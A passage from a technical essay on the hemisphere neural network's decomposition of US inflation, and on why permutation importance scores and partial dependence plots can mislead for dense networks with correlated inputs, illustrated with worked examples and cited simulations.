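Other researchers have used the HNN mainly to explain inflation elsewhere. Tatarinovs and Fals (2024) applied it to inflation and the output gap in the euro area in their student thesis, *Phillips Curve in the Eurozone*. Allon-Pineda (2025) used it to split Philippine inflation into contributions from real activity, expectations and commodity prices in *Inflation Unpacked*, a discussion paper from the central bank of the Philippines. The paper reports that the sub-outputs capture the intended concepts well.

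### Two accounts of 2021

In the January 2022 draft, Goulet Coulombe attributes the 2021 rise in inflation first to a sudden jump in the expectations sub-output and then to a very large output gap from late 2020. A later passage reverses the order, saying that the gap pushed inflation up gently before expectations pushed it up strongly. Goulet Coulombe last revised the working paper in October 2024, and the journal version appeared in 2025. The journal version's abstract attributes the rise to a large positive output gap and doesn't mention expectations.

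A central bank would care about the difference. Higher interest rates can reduce demand, but if the public has lost confidence in the inflation target, the bank must also restore it.

The draft itself gives reasons to doubt the expectations account. Goulet Coulombe traces the jump mainly to two indexes of producer prices, whose growth accelerated faster in the third quarter of 2020 than at any time since 1960. These indexes measure what producers charge, including for raw materials, not what anyone expects. When the group contained only the surveys and past inflation, the expectations sub-output no longer jumped in 2021. "Cost pressure" would have been a better name for that part of the forecast than "expectations".

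Prices also play a small role in Montes-Galdón's model, contributing at most 0.7 points of a rise of about 5 points in trend inflation after the pandemic. But that model is designed to exclude temporary price movements, so it could leave out a brief rise in costs that the HNN includes.

The gap's role in explaining 2021 inflation also depends on which inflation measure and horizon HNN-F predicts. When it predicts headline inflation one quarter ahead, the gap turns negative in the second quarter of 2021, while inflation was still rising. When it predicts core inflation or average inflation over the next year, the gap stays positive from late 2020 on. Activity, prices and costs had all moved outside their usual ranges, often together, so it is uncertain how much of the forecast to attribute to each. Job vacancies, one of the gap's most important inputs, reached a record high in 2021, so the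 networks trained up to 2019 were extrapolating.

### How new branches change the old ones

Another experiment adds two branches to HNN-F. One takes GDP growth in other countries, and the other, the "kitchen sink", takes every FRED-QD series that the original groups leave out. The international branch mostly contributed between −0.5 and 0.5 points before the pandemic. The kitchen sink had a large effect in the 1970s and before the recessions of 1990, 2001 and 2008. Its most important inputs were consumer sentiment, an exchange rate and gaps between interest rates, all of which are forward-looking.

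The gap and the expectations sub-output kept their general shape but shrank, especially in the 1970s. Goulet Coulombe advises caution here because including the kitchen sink changes the definition of both.

A small example shows why. Let A be an activity index and S an index of interest-rate gaps, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let their correlation be 0.8. Suppose inflation is A + S plus noise, and that A predicts S as well as it can along a straight line:

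```
without a branch for S:   1.8A
with a branch for S:      A + S
```

In the first model, the activity sub-output includes all the information activity carries about inflation, including the part that comes through S. In the second, it includes only what activity adds when S is held fixed. Each sub-output is identified within its own model, and a modeller could call either one "the output gap", so readers need to know which other branches a model contains before comparing its gap with another model's.

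New branches can also test economic theories, though the results need careful interpretation. A model by Eric Sims and Jing Cynthia Wu adds credit conditions and the central bank's bond holdings to the Phillips curve. In a regression by Goulet Coulombe, a published index of credit conditions had almost no effect on inflation. A branch with many credit series had an appreciable effect in some periods, which Goulet Coulombe counts as some evidence for the theory. But the branch's index was trained to predict inflation, so its effect is a weaker test of the theory than the same effect from a published index would be. The sign rule also makes the index's coefficient positive regardless of the data. Goulet Coulombe infers the right sign from the index's correlation with a known measure of credit stress, but that correlation is only mild.

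### Is it an output gap?

Goulet Coulombe uses "output gap" loosely, for any hidden indicator of how far demand exceeds supply. Even this loose meaning goes beyond what the network's structure guarantees, which is only that the component is the contribution of 72 activity series to an inflation forecast.

The gap's stability supports its name. Its estimated history is similar whether the training data end in 2000, 2007 or 2019, though the estimates differ somewhat for the years before the 2008 crisis and in the size of the pandemic swings. Conventional gaps often change a lot when new data arrive. The gaps for headline inflation, core inflation and inflation over the next year also share a pattern before the pandemic. After 2008, for example, all three close quickly and then stay slightly negative for most of the 2010s. Adding the CBO gap and a conventional unemployment gap to the inputs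 hardly changed the estimate.

The inputs that most affect the gap are also plausible. Importance scores computed inside the branch are highest for hours worked in manufacturing and job vacancies, and low for GDP and the unemployment rate. Employers who can't find enough workers advertise more jobs and ask existing staff to work longer.

Later events and other research support this reading. In the policy brief, Goulet Coulombe notes that the CKP gap was negative for most of 2021 and began to agree with the HNN's in early 2022, about a year late. A separate study, *The Unemployment-Inflation Tradeoff Revisited*, found unusually tight labour markets in several cross-sectional data sources. Montes-Galdón also found that employment contributed most to the rise in current trend inflation, but cautions that employment reflects both labour supply and demand.

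We would expect this stability from any index trained on the same series to predict closely related targets, so it does not show that the economy has a single gap. Goulet Coulombe ran a more demanding check by training the network on a completely different target, the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The resulting gap looks much more like the conventional ones, in that it is persistent, mostly negative after 2000, and slow to recover from 2008.

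Goulet Coulombe suggests that the Federal Reserve may have had a different view of slack from the one that best explains inflation. This is possible, but it also means the same activity data can produce two different "gaps", depending on what they are used to predict. If the output gap is a fact about the economy, at most one of these gaps measures it well.

The sub-output also depends on the choice of data. With unemployment as the only activity series, the sub-output was much smaller and stayed negative throughout the pandemic. Unemployment may be a poor measure of slack, so this result doesn't necessarily count against the full version, but someone who trusts unemployment could use it to reject the HNN's gap.

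Only evidence from outside the model could show that the sub-output is misnamed. If firms reported idle workers and spare capacity in quarters when it was high, it would not be measuring excess demand, however well it predicted inflation. This could happen if advertising a job became cheaper and employers posted more vacancies without hiring more people. The extra vacancies could raise the sub-output with no change in the balance between demand and supply. Comparing the sub-output with firms' reports of labour shortages each quarter would test the name more directly than more inflation forecasts would.

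## Why variable importance scores say little about a dense network

The hemisphere neural network produces one number per group of series. When a network has no branches, users who want to know what drives a forecast usually turn to variable importance scores, which give one number per input. Goulet Coulombe considers these scores inconclusive for dense networks, because such networks give a small weight to many inputs. Simple arithmetic supports much of this claim, although correlation between the inputs matters more than how the network is connected.

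### How the scores work

Breiman's score, permutation importance, is the increase in a trained model's error when the analyst shuffles one input's values:

```
importance of input j = Σᵢ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with input j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]
```

Here i runs over the observations, yᵢ is the outcome, and L measures the error, for example as a squared difference. Analysts often divide the sum by the number of observations, as in the examples below.

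Suppose a model adds 0.5 × vacancies to the rest of its forecast, and vacancies are 1, 2 and 3 in three successive months. Reordering them as 3, 1, 2 changes the forecasts by 1, −0.5 and −0.5, an average squared change of 0.5. The average over all six orders is 1/3. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, prove that for a linear regression fitted by least squares, the expected importance score is twice the squared coefficient times the input's variance. Here that is 2 × 0.25 × 2/3 = 1/3. The factor of 2 appears because the original value and its replacement both vary.

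With squared errors, the increase in error equals the average squared change in the output, provided that the model's errors are unrelated to the inputs. The calculations below use the change in the output, which can be calculated without outcome data.

Other scores use the network's weights or derivatives. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) describes Garson's method, which multiplies the absolute weights along each path from an input to the output, adds up the products for each input, and divides by the total for all inputs. This method can give different scores for networks that compute the same function. In the first of the two earlier networks for a + b, it gives each input 50%, but in the second it gives 25% to a and 75% to b.

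Pizarroso and colleagues prefer to calculate the derivative of the output with respect to each input at every data point and then summarise these derivatives, for instance by averaging them. The inputs need a common scale, because otherwise a change of units could change the ranking. For both networks that compute a + b, the derivative with respect to each input is correctly 1.

Their further claim that any network that predicts well enough will have the same derivatives fails for correlated inputs. The earlier networks x₁ + x₃ and 2x₁ predict almost equally well at a correlation of 0.99, but the derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₃ are 1 and 1 for the first and 2 and 0 for the second. Derivatives can also miss a threshold. If the forecast jumps when vacancies pass a level that lies between observed values, the derivative may be close to zero at every data point.

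### Two hundred inputs that share the work

Suppose a model's prediction is the plain average of 200 inputs. Each input has a variance of 1, and any two have a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for series that rise and fall with the business cycle.

Shuffling one input changes the prediction by 1/200 of the difference between two unrelated values of that input. The average squared change is 2 × (1/200)², or 0.00005. The prediction has a variance of 0.801, so the input's score is about 0.00006 of that variance.

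If we shuffle all 200 inputs together, moving each month's readings as a block, the model returns its prediction for some other month. The average squared change in the output is then 2 times the output's variance. The 200 separate scores add up to 0.0125 times the variance, or 0.6% of this joint score.

This dilution depends heavily on the correlation. With 200 equally weighted inputs and a correlation of ρ between any two, the separate scores add up to 1/(1 + 199ρ) of the joint score:

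| Correlation between inputs | Sum of the separate scores, as a share of the joint score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.6% |

When the inputs are uncorrelated, each has a score of 0.01 and the scores add up properly. But if we shuffle one input when they are correlated, the other 199 still give roughly the same prediction.

Two models can make similar predictions but have very different importance scores. If a second model averages only ten of the 200 inputs, its predictions have a correlation of 0.99 with those of the first model. But each of the ten inputs has a score of 0.024, about 390 times as high as before, and the other 190 have a score of zero. Someone reading the scores would think that inflation had different causes in the two models.

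The ranking of the inputs can also change when the predictions barely do. Suppose the weights in the first model vary a little, so that one series has a weight of 0.006 and another 0.004. The first series then scores more than twice as high as the second. Swapping the two weights would reverse the ranking of the two series but change a typical prediction by only about 0.1% of the predictions' standard deviation. Two training runs that are identical except for their random starting weights could easily produce predictions that differ by that much.

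*Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026), which applies permutation importance to a problem in topology, warns that the method can underestimate correlated inputs because the model can get similar information from another input. But shuffling doesn't retrain the model, so the model cannot switch to the other input. The score is low only if training has already divided the weight between them. By contrast, *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) states that when a model uses two correlated inputs, the score of either one need not shrink as their correlation approaches 1.

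The 200-input model is a linear regression, so dilution can occur without hidden layers. Goulet Coulombe makes a similar point about any regression with many inputs, including linear ones, and writes that examining the "partial derivatives of 200 things that typically co-move together" borders on the meaningless. Dense wiring alone doesn't cause dilution, since a fully connected network that relied on three weakly correlated series would have three clear scores.

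### Why training spreads the weight

Ridge regression adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights to the training error. This penalty favours sharing weight equally among identical inputs. If two identical inputs need a total weight of 1, the sum of squares is 1 when one input has all the weight and 0.5 when they share it equally. With 200 identical inputs, equal sharing reduces the sum to 0.005. The LASSO, a related method, penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 however the weight is divided into positive shares, so it doesn't favour sharing. It typically sets many weights to exactly zero.

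Early stopping has an effect similar to the ridge penalty. Take a linear model that starts with all its weights at zero, and suppose the outcome is x₁ plus noise, so that the other 199 inputs are irrelevant once x₁ is known. In the first step of ordinary gradient descent, each weight changes in proportion to its input's covariance with the outcome. This covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0.8 for each of the others, so x₁ receives only 0.6% of the total weight. Further training would gradually shift the weight to x₁, but early stopping can end the process before that happens. (Adam, the training algorithm that Goulet Coulombe uses, rescales the step for each weight separately, which makes the first steps nearly equal in size.)

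This may well help forecasting. If 200 series are all noisy measures of the same economic conditions, their average measures those conditions better than any one series does.

### What the cited study found

Goulet Coulombe cites the study by Borup and colleagues of unemployment insurance claims as evidence that the scores are inconclusive. The 722 inputs to their models are the number of claims in an earlier week and 103 Google search terms on each of seven days. They score each input by the standard deviation of its partial dependence plot, divided by the sum of these standard deviations over all inputs, rather than by permutation importance.

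Before the pandemic, past claims were the most important input in every model. Their share of total importance was between 0.25 and 0.45 in linear models fitted with the LASSO, and between about 0.06 and 0.12 in a network with two hidden layers. The network thus made denser use of its inputs, which is consistent with the footnote. But if all inputs were equally important, each would have a share of about 0.0014, so even in the network past claims were far more important than the average input.

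Once the training data included the pandemic, searches about applying for benefits moved up the ranking. In the network's ranking for the prediction made with a full week of search data, "how to file for unemployment" came first and past claims dropped out of the top 25. Borup and colleagues treat these results as informative. The published version, *Mixed-frequency machine learning* (Borup, Rapach and Schütte, 2023), still concludes that the search data were relevant mainly because of the pandemic.

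The joint scores are another reason for doubt. Before the pandemic, the search terms together accounted for 86% to 97% of the importance in the network, compared with 54% to 79% in the LASSO models. Yet in one test, the models with search terms did not predict significantly better than an autoregression when claims were at their pre-pandemic average. Another test, based on how strict government measures were, found that these models had a small advantage outside the strict periods. A large total may therefore consist mostly of hundreds of small effects that add little to accuracy.

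Using inputs densely didn't make the network's forecasts less accurate. With a full week of search data, its typical error on claims without seasonal adjustment was 37% of the autoregression's, while the LASSO's was 50%. The study supports the claim that networks use inputs densely, but only part of the claim about the scores. The network's scores showed a few dominant inputs and a change of regime, but they are a poor guide to how much the hundreds of minor inputs matter.

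### Shuffled data that could never occur

Shuffling also creates combinations of inputs that were not in the training data. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that takes both sex and pregnancy status as inputs. After shuffling, pregnant men appear in the data as often as pregnant women. The model's predictions for pregnant men depend on how it extrapolates, but they count toward the score like any others.

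To measure the effect, Hooker and Mentch simulated outcomes from a known formula with ten inputs, each between 0 and 1:

```
y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise
```

The inputs were independent, except that x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 in one version. Each simulation fitted a linear regression, a random forest and a network with one hidden layer of 20 units to 2,000 observations, then ranked the inputs by permutation importance.

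When all the inputs were independent, all three methods ranked them correctly. When x₁ and x₂ were correlated, the forest and the network ranked them above x₃, x₄ and x₅, whose coefficients are the same as theirs, and often above x₉, whose coefficient is larger. The linear regression still ranked the inputs correctly. When Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, more data removed the bias if the correlation was weak but not if it was strong.

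A simpler simulation shows the cause. The outcome was x₁ plus noise, and x₂ was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The data lay near the diagonal of a square, and shuffling spread the points across the whole square. Away from the diagonal, the forest averaged observations from distant parts of the data, so its predictions changed with x₂, which made x₂ appear important.

Across 100 trained networks, the predictions varied much more away from the data than near it. Prediction errors at shuffled points raise the importance score even if they average zero, because the score is an average of squared changes in the prediction. If a network's prediction for a shuffled point is too high by 0.3 half the time and too low by 0.3 the other half, the average squared change rises by 0.09.

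The linear regression did well partly because the true formula was linear, so extending its straight lines beyond the data gave the right answers. A linear model with the wrong terms would not have this advantage.

Extrapolation errors tend to raise the scores of correlated inputs, while dilution lowers them. A modest score in a dense network could therefore belong to an important input whose weight is spread over the inputs correlated with it, or to an unimportant input whose score was inflated by extrapolation.

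### Conditional shuffling and refitting

Hooker and Mentch recommend several alternatives. In conditional permutation, the analyst replaces a value only with one that is plausible given the other inputs. A month with many vacancies might get the vacancy figure of another month with similar employment and hours. The analyst can also train a new model without the input and measure how much accuracy falls. A third option is to shuffle the input and train a new model on the shuffled data, which keeps the number of inputs the same.

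In the ten-input simulation, these methods ranked the inputs in the same order, apart from random variation, and gave x₁ and x₂ lower scores when the two were correlated. The choice of method can also affect the ranking in real data. In a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but low when Hooker and Mentch shuffled its values and retrained the model.

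The lower scores do not mean that the ordinary ones were wrong, because the methods answer different questions. Suppose we know that the true function is x₁ + x₂, so extrapolation causes no errors, and both inputs are normally distributed with a variance of 1:

| Change to the data | Score, correlation 0 | Score, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle x₁ alone | 2 | 2 |
| Replace x₁ with a value plausible given x₂ | 2 | 0.38 |
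| Shuffle x₁ and x₂ together | 4 | 7.6 |

The first row measures how much the function uses x₁, and the second measures how much x₁ adds once x₂ is known. Dropping x₁ and refitting measures the same thing as the second row but gives a score half as large. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) makes this connection and warns that conditional scores can greatly understate the importance of highly correlated inputs.

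Conditional permutation makes dilution worse for the 200-input average. The other 199 inputs predict about 80% of each input's variance, so the conditional scores are only a fifth of the unconditional scores, which were already tiny. The method avoids extrapolation, but it shows only that no single series is needed, which does not explain the forecast.

The alternatives also have practical limits. Conditional permutation needs observations that are similar in all the other inputs, and a data set of 234 quarters has few of those. Refitting without each of about a hundred series in turn would take roughly four days, since Goulet Coulombe needs about an hour on a laptop to train the 300 networks behind the HNN's historical sub-outputs.

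### A later test of the extrapolation problem

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose a version of conditional permutation that keeps the new points close to the data. They transform each input to have a normal distribution, predict it from the other inputs, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert the result back to the original scale. If the transformed inputs are jointly normal, which means the original inputs have a Gaussian copula, the new points have exactly the same distribution as the original ones.

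They also repeated the ten-input simulation. The forest's scores again overstated the importance of x₁ and x₂, but the network's ordinary permutation scores stayed close to their values for independent inputs. The network's mean squared error on new data was about 0.01, the variance of the noise, so it had learned the formula almost perfectly. Extrapolation therefore need not distort a network's scores, at least when the function is smooth and the network is well trained.

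Borgonovo and colleagues nevertheless count the ordinary scores as wrong, because they use the conditional score as the true value. For x₁, that value is 0.167 with independent inputs and 0.033 with a correlation of 0.9. By this standard, ordinary shuffling would give a wrong score even for a model that reproduced the formula exactly. The gap between the ordinary and conditional scores therefore doesn't measure extrapolation error alone.

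The same problem affects their results on house prices in Boston, a data set with 506 observations and 13 inputs. They describe the overall effect of extrapolation on the network as low, although the network's ordinary score for access to highways was about 300% higher than its conditional score. Both can be true because the most important inputs stayed the same, and correlation alone can produce a gap of that size. In the table above, for example, the ordinary score is more than five times the conditional one without any extrapolation error.

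Extrapolation clearly distorted the importance scores badly in a linear regression with a term for every pair of inputs. A zoning variable scored about 220, although house prices had a variance of only 84, and its score fell to 0.72 under conditional permutation. Shapley values for the same regression were calculated using a prediction of −1,000 for a house worth 8.8 (both in thousands of dollars). This regression predicted new data better than the network or the forest did, so a model that predicts well can still give unreasonable predictions on shuffled data.

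*TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for whether extrapolation has inflated a score. In its simulations, the ordinary scores of correlated inputs were much higher than their conditional scores. The table shows that such a gap alone would not prove extrapolation, so a separate test is useful.

### Scoring whole groups

Shuffling a whole group together avoids much of the dilution. If 30 of the 200 inputs describe the labour market, the analyst replaces each month's 30 labour readings with the full set from another month. In the 200-input average, the labour market's score is then 0.045 of the output's variance, 24 times the sum of its 30 separate scores.

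The group score still needs careful reading because it is based on squares. Labour has 15% of the total weight but only 2.3% of the joint score for all 200 inputs. In this example, taking the square root of the score recovers the weight.

We cannot calculate a group's joint score from its inputs' separate scores, as Hooker and Mentch point out. If x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, each input has a separate score of 2 in both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. But the joint score is 7.2 for the sum and 0.8 for the difference, because the inputs mostly cancel in the difference. Similarly, when a function computes the gap between two interest rates, each rate can look important even if the gap hardly moves.

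Moving the labour readings as a block preserves their relationships with one another but still breaks their relationship with prices. A dense network may therefore have to predict inflation from the labour market of 2021 combined with the prices of 1982.

In an additive network with separate groups, this mismatch doesn't matter, because the price terms cancel. The labour branch receives only labour readings that occurred together, and the average squared change in the forecast is twice the variance of the labour market's sub-output, regardless of prices. The user can therefore calculate the group's score from the sub-output without shuffling. The way training divides the forecast between two correlated groups can still be uncertain, but extrapolation doesn't add to that uncertainty.

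### Scores inside the HNN's branches

Each branch of the HNN is itself a dense network, so finding out which series matter within it raises the earlier problems again. Goulet Coulombe applies permutation importance to the sub-output h of each branch:

```
score = 100 × [ average of (h after shuffling − h before)² / variance of h − 1 ]
```

Shuffling an irrelevant series leaves h unchanged, so the average squared change is zero and the score is −100. If a branch depends on only one series, shuffling that series replaces each value of h with an unrelated one, so the average squared change is twice the variance of h and the score is about +100. A negative score therefore does not mean that a series makes the forecast worse. If the gap's sub-output were an equal average of its 72 series, with pairwise correlations of 0.8, every series would score about −99.95.

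Goulet Coulombe shuffles all four lags and three moving averages of a series together. These seven inputs are closely related, so separate scores would have diluted the importance of the series even further.

In HNN-F's output gap branch, most of the series ranked just below manufacturing hours and job vacancies measure employment in particular sectors. Capacity utilisation, the share of productive capacity in use, was the only traditional measure of slack in the top 25. In the short-run expectations branch, the University of Michigan's consumer survey scored highest. Past inflation was in the top four, and two producer price indexes ranked slightly above the remaining series.

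Variable importance scores are averages over the whole sample, so they don't show what drove a particular episode. The Michigan survey mattered most over six decades, but Goulet Coulombe attributes the 2021 jump in the expectations sub-output mainly to the producer price indexes.

A high score also doesn't show that the branch needs a particular series. When Goulet Coulombe added unit labour costs to the model, they ranked high, but the estimated gap hardly changed, evidently because other activity series already contained the same information. Adding the CBO and unemployment gaps had equally little effect, but neither reached the top 25, so the scores did not show that all three additions were redundant for estimating the gap.

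Small groups reduce dilution. If the inputs have equal weights and correlations of 0.8, the separate scores add up to 29% of the joint score in a branch with four series, 1.7% in a branch with 72, and 0.6% in a model with 200. Hours and vacancies stood out more clearly in the gap's branch than this calculation might suggest. The scores were more evenly spread in the "kitchen sink" branch, and Goulet Coulombe notes that many series beyond the top few contribute to it.

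## When partial dependence plots mislead and when they are exact

An importance score doesn't show whether more vacancies raise the forecast or lower it, or whether their effect levels off. A partial dependence plot is meant to show both. In Friedman's definition, its height at a value v is the average prediction with input j set to v in every row of the data:

```
PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(row i with input j set to v)
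```

Repeating this for a range of values gives the curve. Take the model f = a + ab, where a is labour-market tightness and b is energy prices, and four months of data:

| Month | a | b | Forecast | Forecast if a = 0 | Forecast if a = 1 | Forecast if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
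| Average | | | | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The last row gives the plot, a straight line with a slope of 2. Apart from a constant, the plot equals the single-input term from functional ANOVA with the inputs treated as independent, so both depend on the average energy price in the same way. The calculation also uses a forecast for a month with a slack labour market and energy prices at 3, although no such month occurred.

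### Exact for a separate group

The definition also works for several inputs at once, as in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (2026). For the labour market, we set all 30 series to their readings in one month, A, and average the forecasts over the price readings of every month. Thirty inputs don't fit on one axis, so we repeat this for each month and plot the results as a time series.

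Suppose the model is a sum of a labour-market part and a price part, g(A) + h(B). Then:

```
PD(A) = (1/n) Σᵢ [g(A) + h(Bᵢ)]
      = g(A) + (1/n) Σᵢ h(Bᵢ)
```

The last term is the same number for every A, so the partial dependence on the group is its sub-output plus a constant. Correlation between the groups makes no difference, because g and h each still receive only readings that occurred together. (If both branches also take the date as an input, the constant becomes a function of the date, which is the same ambiguity as before.)

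In a branched network, we can read g directly and don't need the partial dependence plot. The plot is more useful for a dense network whose trained function happens to be additive between the groups, because it then extracts a sub-output that no single unit computes.

Hooker and Mentch prove that, for a linear model, the partial dependence plot of a single input is a straight line whose slope is that input's coefficient, however strongly the inputs are correlated. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, advises against using partial dependence plots when inputs are highly correlated, because the plots assume independence. This advice is sensible for a model of unknown form but too broad for an additive model.

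An additive model's partial dependence plot also has no sampling error once we centre the curve. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of rows to average over affects the centred curve only when the plotted input interacts with other inputs, so without interactions ten rows give the same curve as ten thousand.

The plot is exact for the model, but the model may still be wrong about the economy. The plot is also guaranteed to be exact only for a whole group of inputs. Vacancies and unemployment can interact within the labour-market branch, so a plot for vacancies alone has all the problems described below.

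### Products and flat curves

If the model multiplies its two parts, the same calculation gives

```
PD(A) = g(A) × (1/n) Σᵢ h(Bᵢ)
```

The plot now shows g times the average of h, again regardless of correlation. If h averages 3, the curve is g stretched threefold, and it still shows percentage changes in g correctly. If h averages −1, the curve is g upside down, and if h averages zero, the curve is flat.

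A partial dependence plot can be flat even when the input affects the forecast. Suppose the forecast is f = x₁x₂, where the inputs are independent and each averages zero. The plot for x₁ is x₁ times the average of x₂, which is zero everywhere, and the plot for x₂ is zero for the same reason. Yet when x₂ is 2, raising x₁ by 1 raises the forecast by 2. An importance score based on how much these curves vary, like the one Borup and colleagues used for their search terms, would also be zero for both inputs.

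Selbæk and Hammer (2026) prove in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that when the inputs are independent, the sum of the centred partial dependence curves and the model's average prediction is the best additive approximation to the model, as measured by mean squared error. The remaining error comes from interactions between inputs, which no set of single-input curves could show.

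Liu and Hiabu construct a case with three independent inputs:

```
f = x₁² × x₂ × (1 + x₃)
```

The average of x₃ is −1, so 1 + x₃ averages zero and the plots for x₁ and x₂ are flat. The plot for x₃ is the line −(1 + x₃), because x₁² averages 1 and x₂ averages −1. Someone who saw all three plots would conclude that only x₃ matters. Liu and Hiabu fitted several kinds of model to 100,000 simulated observations, and the plot for x₁ was close to zero for all of them.

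Liu and Hiabu's method, Tensor Separation Learning, builds a model from products whose factors are all positive. An average of positive numbers is always positive, so the partial dependence of each product on an input always has the shape of that input's factor. To allow negative predictions, the method subtracts one such product from another. The effects of the two products can still cancel in the curve for their difference, so they plot the products separately. In the three-input example, the separate curves recovered the quadratic effect of x₁.

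Even when all the factors are positive, the data may not determine them. Suppose two inputs are always either both negative or both positive. When both are negative, we can double the first factor and halve the second without changing any prediction we can check against the data. The left half of the first factor's plot then becomes twice as high relative to the right half. The plot describes the fitted factor correctly in both cases, even though the two versions fit the data equally well.

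The result extends to what economists call weak separability, f = F(g(A), h(B)), where F rises with g. The partial dependence on the labour group A is then an average of functions that all rise with g, so it also rises with g. It therefore ranks labour-market conditions correctly, and weak separability determines nothing about g beyond this ranking.

### Combinations that never occurred

Let x₁ (labour) and x₃ (energy) each take the values 0, 1 and 2, and suppose they never differ by more than 1. That leaves seven combinations, and the data contain one month of each. Two models fit these months equally well:

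```
model 1:   x₁ + x₃
model 2:   x₁ + x₃ + 14 × ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − 1.5)
```

The extra unit in model 2 outputs zero in all seven months, because x₃ − x₁ is never above 1. But when we set x₁ to 0 in the two months in which x₃ is 2, the unit switches on and adds 7 points to each forecast, which raises the average over seven months by 2:

| x₁ set to | Partial dependence, model 1 | Partial dependence, model 2 |
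|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |

In the first plot, a tighter labour market always raises inflation, while in the second it first lowers inflation and then raises it. Forecasts for months like those in the data cannot show which plot to believe.

Nothing in training pushes a dense network to remove such a unit, apart from any penalty on large weights. An additive network can't contain the unit, because it takes inputs from both groups. In this example, the seven months also determine the labour curve of any additive model that fits them. They include x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1 with x₃ = 0, and x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 2 with x₃ = 1. In both pairs, the forecast rises by 1 as x₁ increases.

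Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, shows that trained networks have this problem. Apley simulated an outcome equal to x₁ + x₂² plus noise, with the two inputs close to a diagonal line, then trained a network with ten hidden units on 200 observations and repeated this with 50 new data sets. The networks fitted about as well as the noise allowed, with a cross-validated r² between 0.965 and 0.975 against a theoretical value of 0.972. Many of their partial dependence curves were still too inaccurate to be useful. The networks were not additive away from the diagonal, even though the true function was.

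Selbæk and Hammer provide more recent figures. They add up a model's partial dependence curves, use the sum to predict the model's own output on new data, and report the R², the share of the output's variation that the sum reproduces. In one set of simulations, they generated 2,000 observations with eight inputs and varied the correlation between every pair of inputs. They also calculated the R² after multiplying each curve by its own best-fitting coefficient. At a correlation of 0.85, the results were:

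| Model | R² of the summed curves | R² after rescaling each curve |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Support vector machine | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Dense network | 0.54 | 0.81 |

With independent inputs, rescaling changed the network's R² by at most 0.3%. It raised R² by 2.4% at a correlation of 0.3, 18% at 0.6 and 59% at 0.85. The network's curves had a roughly useful shape but the wrong scale, which is a serious fault if the user wants answers in percentage points.

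Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but did not test, that tree-based models do better because their predictions away from the data stay within the range of values they learned, while a network's can go beyond it. Extrapolation can't explain the whole shortfall, because the simulated outcome included interactions and the models predicted probabilities, which are not additive even when the underlying score is.

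Partial dependence plots of tree-based models can also be inaccurate. Heiß and colleagues simulated the function x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂ with a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂. The true partial dependence on x₁ is a line with slope 1. For a well-tuned gradient boosting model trained on 1,250 observations, the estimated curve had a mean squared error of 0.28, compared with a variance of about 1 for the true curve. With 10,000 observations and plots computed on held-out data, the error was still 0.18.

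A model with a smooth curve for every input and a smooth surface for every pair had an error of only 0.005 at the smaller sample size. It extrapolated well because it could represent the true function. The study did not include neural networks.

### Many faint curves

Goulet Coulombe's complaint that these plots are inconclusive for dense networks concerns a different problem, the number of inputs that contribute to the forecast. In the model that averages 200 inputs, each input's plot is a line with a slope of 1/200. Moving one input from two standard deviations below its average to two above changes the forecast by 0.02, about 2% of the forecast's standard deviation. On axes wide enough to show the forecast's range, all 200 lines look flat.

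The flat lines are correct here because the model is additive, so the 200 contributions sum exactly to the forecast. If all 30 labour series make the same move together, the forecast changes by 0.6, and the partial dependence on the group shows this clearly. Dilution therefore makes single-input plots uninformative but not wrong, and grouping the inputs largely solves the problem. Grouping does not prevent cancellation between groups or extrapolation to unseen combinations of them.

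### Plots that show interactions

Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, which Goldstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, draw one curve per observation instead of the average. In the four-month example, the curves are lines with slopes of 1, 1, 2 and 4, and the partial dependence plot is their average. For f = x₁x₂, half of the lines rise and half fall, so the plot shows the interaction that the average hid. If an input has no interactions, its curves are all parallel.

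ICE plots still include combinations that never occurred. In model 2, the curve for a month with x₃ = 2 passes through 9, 3 and 4, but the 9 doesn't affect any realistic forecast. In Hooker and Mentch's ten-input simulation, the network's ICE curves diverged considerably from the true relationship when x₁ and x₂ were strongly correlated. Hooker and Mentch drew a solid line where each curve was plausible given the other inputs, which at least lets readers see which parts are implausible.

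Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) note in *NObSP* that the plots can also become cluttered. With 200 inputs and 234 quarters, there would be 46,800 curves.

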